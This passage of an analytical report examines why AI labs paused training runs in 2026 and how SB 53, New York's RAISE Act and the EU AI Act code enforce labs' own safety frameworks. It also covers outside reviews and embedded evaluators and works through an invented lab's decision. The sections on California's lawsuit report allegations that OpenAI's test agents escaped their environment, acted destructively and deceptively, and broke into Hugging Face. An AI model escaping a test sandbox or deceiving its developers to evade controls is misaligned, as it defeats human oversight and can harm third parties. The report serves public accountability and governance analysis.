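Neither company has admitted to continuing in 2025 or 2026 when its own rule clearly required a stop. The closest case is GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI and its critics disagree about what the framework required. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in may reveal more evidence about OpenAI's safeguards.

Smaller failures are better documented and may be more typical. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about training tasks as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training too long. A reviewer with many warnings to get through could cause this by marking one as a mistake, without any executive deciding to break a rule. Anthropic is now tightening the conditions for dismissing a warning, which is a more useful remedy here than a stricter threshold.

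### What started the pauses

Incidents clearly started three of the eight stops in 2026: OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's summer pause. Another three came from the judgement of staff or leaders: Anthropic's April freeze, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's November delay. A written threshold started the Astra slowdown, and both an incident and a threshold led to the hold on OpenAI's largest run. OpenAI also paused the internal deployment of one model after incidents, which would add another case to the first group.

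Among the pauses the public knows about, incidents and judgement have started more than thresholds have. Eight stops are too few to conclude much more. If they were a random sample of all such decisions, one threshold case in eight would be compatible with thresholds causing anywhere from under 1% to 53% of stops. But the sample isn't random, since all eight come from two companies within eight months, and several have related causes.

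The count may also leave out pauses that nobody has disclosed. Anthropic described its April freeze in a post at the end of August, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only after a newspaper reported it. Companies also have a reason to publicise the pauses that make them look careful. A threshold can work without causing a pause, as it did with Claude Opus 4, so the count probably understates what thresholds achieve.

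Most of the details come from the companies. The main exception is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has also given METR wide access to its records and staff, initially for eight weeks, to investigate Anthropic's own July incidents. These inquiries can establish what the models did, but are less likely to show how close each company came to carrying on.

Incidents have some merit as a trigger for a pause, because outsiders can often see them and they are hard to explain away. But a company that waits for one has already let some harm happen. That was tolerable in 2026 because the known damage was limited, but a pause would come too late if the first incident were irreversible.

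### The invented case

The invented lab has an unclear test result and has had no incident, so what it does on 1 March depends on which company it copies.

| Example | What the lab does | Start | Cost of delay | Safeguard at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Treats the unclear result as a crossing, and finishes the safeguard first | 26 April | $400 million | Finished |
| OpenAI, after its two incidents | Starts on time, because nothing has gone wrong | 1 March | None | Needs 8 more weeks |
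| OpenAI, Astra | Waits for tighter security, which took OpenAI three weeks after its first finding | 22 March | $150 million | Needs 5 more weeks |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Waits six weeks, then decides whether to extend the delay | 12 April | $300 million | Needs 2 more weeks |

Only the first example makes the start of the run depend on the unfinished safeguard. Under the last example, the lab's leaders would have to decide on 12 April whether to wait another two weeks, with $300 million already spent and the rival four weeks from its release.

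## Laws and outside evaluators that hold a company to its rule

A company that sets the length of its own pause can also shorten it. Governments can make that harder by legally requiring the company to follow its published framework. Outside evaluators can examine the company's evidence and publish their assessment. So far, a company doesn't need approval from either before it starts a training run.

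### How a published framework becomes a legal duty

Lawmakers require each large developer to write, publish and follow a framework. They have mostly avoided writing capability thresholds into law, which could go out of date within months. The company still chooses its own rule, but it can break the law by ignoring that rule.

California was the first to hold AI companies to their safety rules by law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must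 come from the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of internal use.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with text close to California's law. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act has no such ban, so New York will hold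 a company to the company's own standard without setting a minimum.

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. The code's chapter on safety and security allows a company to proceed with development, release or use only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. This is a pause-or-proceed rule, although the company proposes the test for "acceptable".

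| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What the company publishes | Its framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The same | Summaries of its framework and model reports where needed to manage the risk. The EU's AI Office gets the full versions |
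| Must it follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
| How it may change the framework | Freely, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | The same | Freely, but it must give the AI Office the new text within five business days |
| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | The European Commission, through the AI Office |
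| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of the three requires an outsider's consent before a company loosens its rule. In the two states, the company can act on the looser rule and publish it up to 30 days later. Anthropic's own policy sets an earlier deadline, requiring the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

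The American fines are also small beside the cost of stopping. An eight-week delay would cost the invented lab $400 million, or $1 million about every three hours and 20 minutes. California would have to prove 400 violations for its fines to match that loss, and the California Legislature did not specify how to count violations when a forbidden run continues for weeks. European fines can be much larger. If the lab had revenue of $20 billion, it could be fined $600 million, which would deter it from proceeding if it thought the chance of paying the full amount was above two in three.

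A company found to have broken its framework could lose more than the fine, because customers might leave and injured parties might cite the finding in their own lawsuits. But those losses are uncertain and come later, while the saving from going ahead is immediate.

### Why a vague promise is safer than a precise one

If a law enforces whatever promises a company writes, specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague. Suppose one lab promises that no run will start until its safeguard has blocked 99% of attacks in an outside test. An attorney general could prove a breach with a single test report. If another lab promises only to apply "appropriate" safeguards, the attorney general would need experts to argue that the safeguards were inappropriate, and the lab would bring its own experts.

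Critics can check whether a company has kept a specific promise, as a dispute over the Astra models shows. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group said the company had not done so. The group would have had little basis for its complaint if OpenAI had promised only to consider the danger.

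California and New York law both contain provisions that could limit vagueness to some extent. California prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the codified New York text, requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, whereas California requires it only to describe how it "approaches" them. New York's new office can also make rules to implement the act, and might use them to specify how much detail is enough.

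Regular audits would also help, but neither state requires them. A California Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier draft of SB 53 with yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give auditors time to develop their field, but the enacted law doesn't include them. *An Act to amend the general business law and the public officers law*, a separate New York State Senate bill, concerns outside verifiers who would check whether a company follows its framework. The company would hire the verifier, so the arrangement would work best if someone else had to approve the choice.

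### Two documents at OpenAI and Anthropic

If vague promises are legally safer, companies might keep their precise ones out of the documents that the law enforces. OpenAI and Anthropic have both separated their precise promises from those documents.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In it, OpenAI designates the new document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. The new document also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the EU code. The Preparedness Framework still covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", according to OpenAI's announcement.

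The highest of the legal document's three tiers for cyberattacks closely matches the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, but the legal document leaves out the instruction to halt development. In the legal document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", for which it gives no number. California could therefore try to enforce the promise about release, but would find it much harder to enforce a halt in training.

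OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, but this statement does not commit it to doing so again.

The legal document is broader than the Preparedness Framework in other respects. It defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the framework's. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risks that OpenAI dropped from the framework in 2025. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it.

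Anthropic describes its RSP as voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents, chiefly a Frontier Compliance Framework published in December 2025. It says this keeps the RSP focused on its most important measures. The two also use different definitions, and the RSP reserves "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead is in the RSP, so California can enforce it as part of a framework only if Anthropic has adopted it in its compliance documents.

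There is a reasonable case for keeping a separate voluntary policy, because a company that risked a fine for every missed goal would set less ambitious ones. The ban on misleading statements also gives the voluntary policy some legal weight, since a company could be liable if it claimed to halt dangerous runs while secretly continuing them. But the company can still openly withdraw the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026. OpenAI's instruction to stop training is in its voluntary policy, but a rule that has to withstand pressure should be in the document that is harder to abandon.

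### California's suit against OpenAI

Besides SB 53, California has relied on laws much older than frontier AI. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and later incidents. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and nuisance. Those laws allow a court to order a company to change what it does, whereas SB 53 provides only fines when a company breaks its framework.

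The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively, and deliberately removed protections while training and testing them. It says OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped the test environment, and discovered the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

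California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling investigators. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, along with redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications.

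No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). That response addresses the demand for better safeguards more directly than the claim that OpenAI had earlier misled people. If the state can show that the company publicly promised constant oversight and did not provide it, the case could discourage other companies from making promises they do not intend to keep, but it could also discourage them from making promises at all.

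The suit also shows a gap in California's reporting rules. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will allow 72 hours. But most of SB 53's definition of such an incident requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Even a break-in by hundreds of agents might not count if it injured nobody, unless it met that test.

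### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Courts usually act after the damage is done, but an outside reviewer can criticise a company's reasoning earlier, as METR did with Anthropic's claims about automated research. The RSP requires such a review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the omissions are that serious. Anthropic determined in November that it had met the threshold, so the requirement may soon apply.

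Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but has to consult the board and get the Trust's approval. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not have a family member, partner or housemate at the company. Anthropic also rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on work from companies like itself, because they might hesitate to criticise a customer.

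Reviewers see the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They then publish their view of the report's evidence, its conclusions and what was cut from the public version. They must not reveal confidential information but are otherwise free to publish criticism, including of how Anthropic treated them during the review.

The reviewer normally receives a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. It arrives within a week of the board and the Trust getting it, and the reviewer then has 30 days to comment, so the public may have to wait 37 days to learn that an expert disagrees. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust see the report, but a reviewer could still only advise them.

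The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer, but the RSP does not require its consent to drop one, so an organisation that publishes a harsh review might not be invited back. A fixed term covering several reports would make reviewers less afraid of this.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

An embedded evaluator has access like an employee's and can watch a model develop instead of reading about it afterwards. Amodei says Anthropic voluntarily committed to embedding evaluators and has begun working with them. He adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

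Letting outside evaluators see a company's records could be very useful because warnings often appear before anyone writes a report. If California is right about the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an outsider with that access might have noticed that agents were leaving their test environment. An evaluator could also see whether a dissenting report had changed anything, or whether staff had dismissed an alert to keep a run going.

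Embedded evaluators can publish only what their agreements with each company allow. METR's October assessment of Anthropic appeared without most of its key evidence, and this kind of compromise is likely to be common. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement may discover a serious danger and be unable to describe it. One solution would be to let evaluators report in full to a regulator, even when the public gets only a summary.

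A company that voluntarily gives outside evaluators access can usually withdraw it when the agreement allows or expires. This matters most when an evaluator is about to deliver bad news. A law could require the regulator's consent to end the arrangement early, much as a lab could require its board's consent to remove an internal reviewer. Evaluators who work beside a team for years may also come to share its view of which warnings are normal, so rotating them regularly would help.

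Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This protection is strong, but the law does not list outside evaluators among the recipients, so an employee in a dispute like the one at OpenAI in October could not rely on it if they spoke only to METR.

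### Proposals to let outsiders stop a run

Several proposals would go beyond advice. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by AI company employees, called for an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not specify who would use them or at what level of danger.

Dario Amodei proposes more specific legislation, built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its successors, and pacing the frontier. The speed limits include the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. The plan would also let the government block training it considered too risky.

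Such a power would settle the third enforcement question, whether someone who gains nothing from going on can order a stop. Its effect would depend heavily on whether runs are allowed by default. If a run may start unless an agency objects, the agency has to show danger with incomplete evidence, as Thiokol's engineers had to. If a run needs approval first, the company has to show safety, but an understaffed agency could hold up harmless work for months. Embedded evaluators would help in either case because the agency would not have to start its investigation from nothing.

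Anthropic also says in the RSP that the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is adequate. It wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence so that companies have less reason to move to the most lenient country. Amodei's plan is therefore consistent with what Anthropic had already written, although for now the company decides for itself.

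Companies could instead agree among themselves to stop at the same point. This would weaken the argument that a careful lab merely hands the lead to a careless one by pausing. But antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, so a joint delay could be illegal. The companies would also need a way to catch cheating without revealing their secrets to one another. A government could deal with the legal problem by authorising the agreement, and evaluators inside each company could check compliance. China is the harder problem, because an American agreement would not bind its developers. Amodei wants Washington to seek coordination with Beijing on safety while keeping its export controls, and welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents.

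### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. An established lab can pay for audits and survive a 90-day wait more easily than a young competitor, and it may have helped write the tests that everyone has to pass.

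The charge of regulatory capture is serious, but it applies to some parts of the plan more than others. A speed limit on models that advance the frontier restricts the leading companies first, including Anthropic. California and New York already exempt developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the framework requirement, and Anthropic says in the RSP that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Capture is a greater danger in the choice of evaluators and tests, because the large companies employ many of the people who understand the models. Conflict-of-interest rules and public funding for evaluators would address that danger while keeping the power to stop a run.

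Another objection is that a government could misuse the power, for example by blocking a company it disliked or approving a dangerous model it wanted for the military. Requiring it to publish its reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court would limit the abuse but could delay an urgent stop. The law could let the agency order a short stop immediately but require it to defend any longer one.

### The invented case

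Suppose the invented lab is large enough for all these laws to apply, and its 1 March start falls in 2027. Its rule requires it to wait until the safeguard is ready on 26 April.

| Situation | What the lab must do on 1 March | What happens if it starts anyway |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, with the rule in its legal framework | Wait | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, with the rule only in a voluntary policy | Nothing, though it must not mislead the public about the policy | No fine for breaking a framework |
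| SB 53, after loosening the legal framework on 20 February | Nothing. It has until 22 March to publish the change | No fine, if it publishes on time |
| RAISE Act, with the rule in its legal framework | Wait | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| EU code | Wait unless it has determined that the risk is acceptable | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
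| Amodei's proposal, if enacted | Wait if the government blocks the run | Depends on the penalties in the law |

The laws require little in response to the unclear test result. Neither California nor New York requires a public report to start a run, and the lab has had no incident to disclose. Both states would receive confidential summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. If the lab followed Anthropic's procedure and sent a Risk Report to its board on 1 March, an outside reviewer's objections might not appear until 7 April, when the run would be more than five weeks old.
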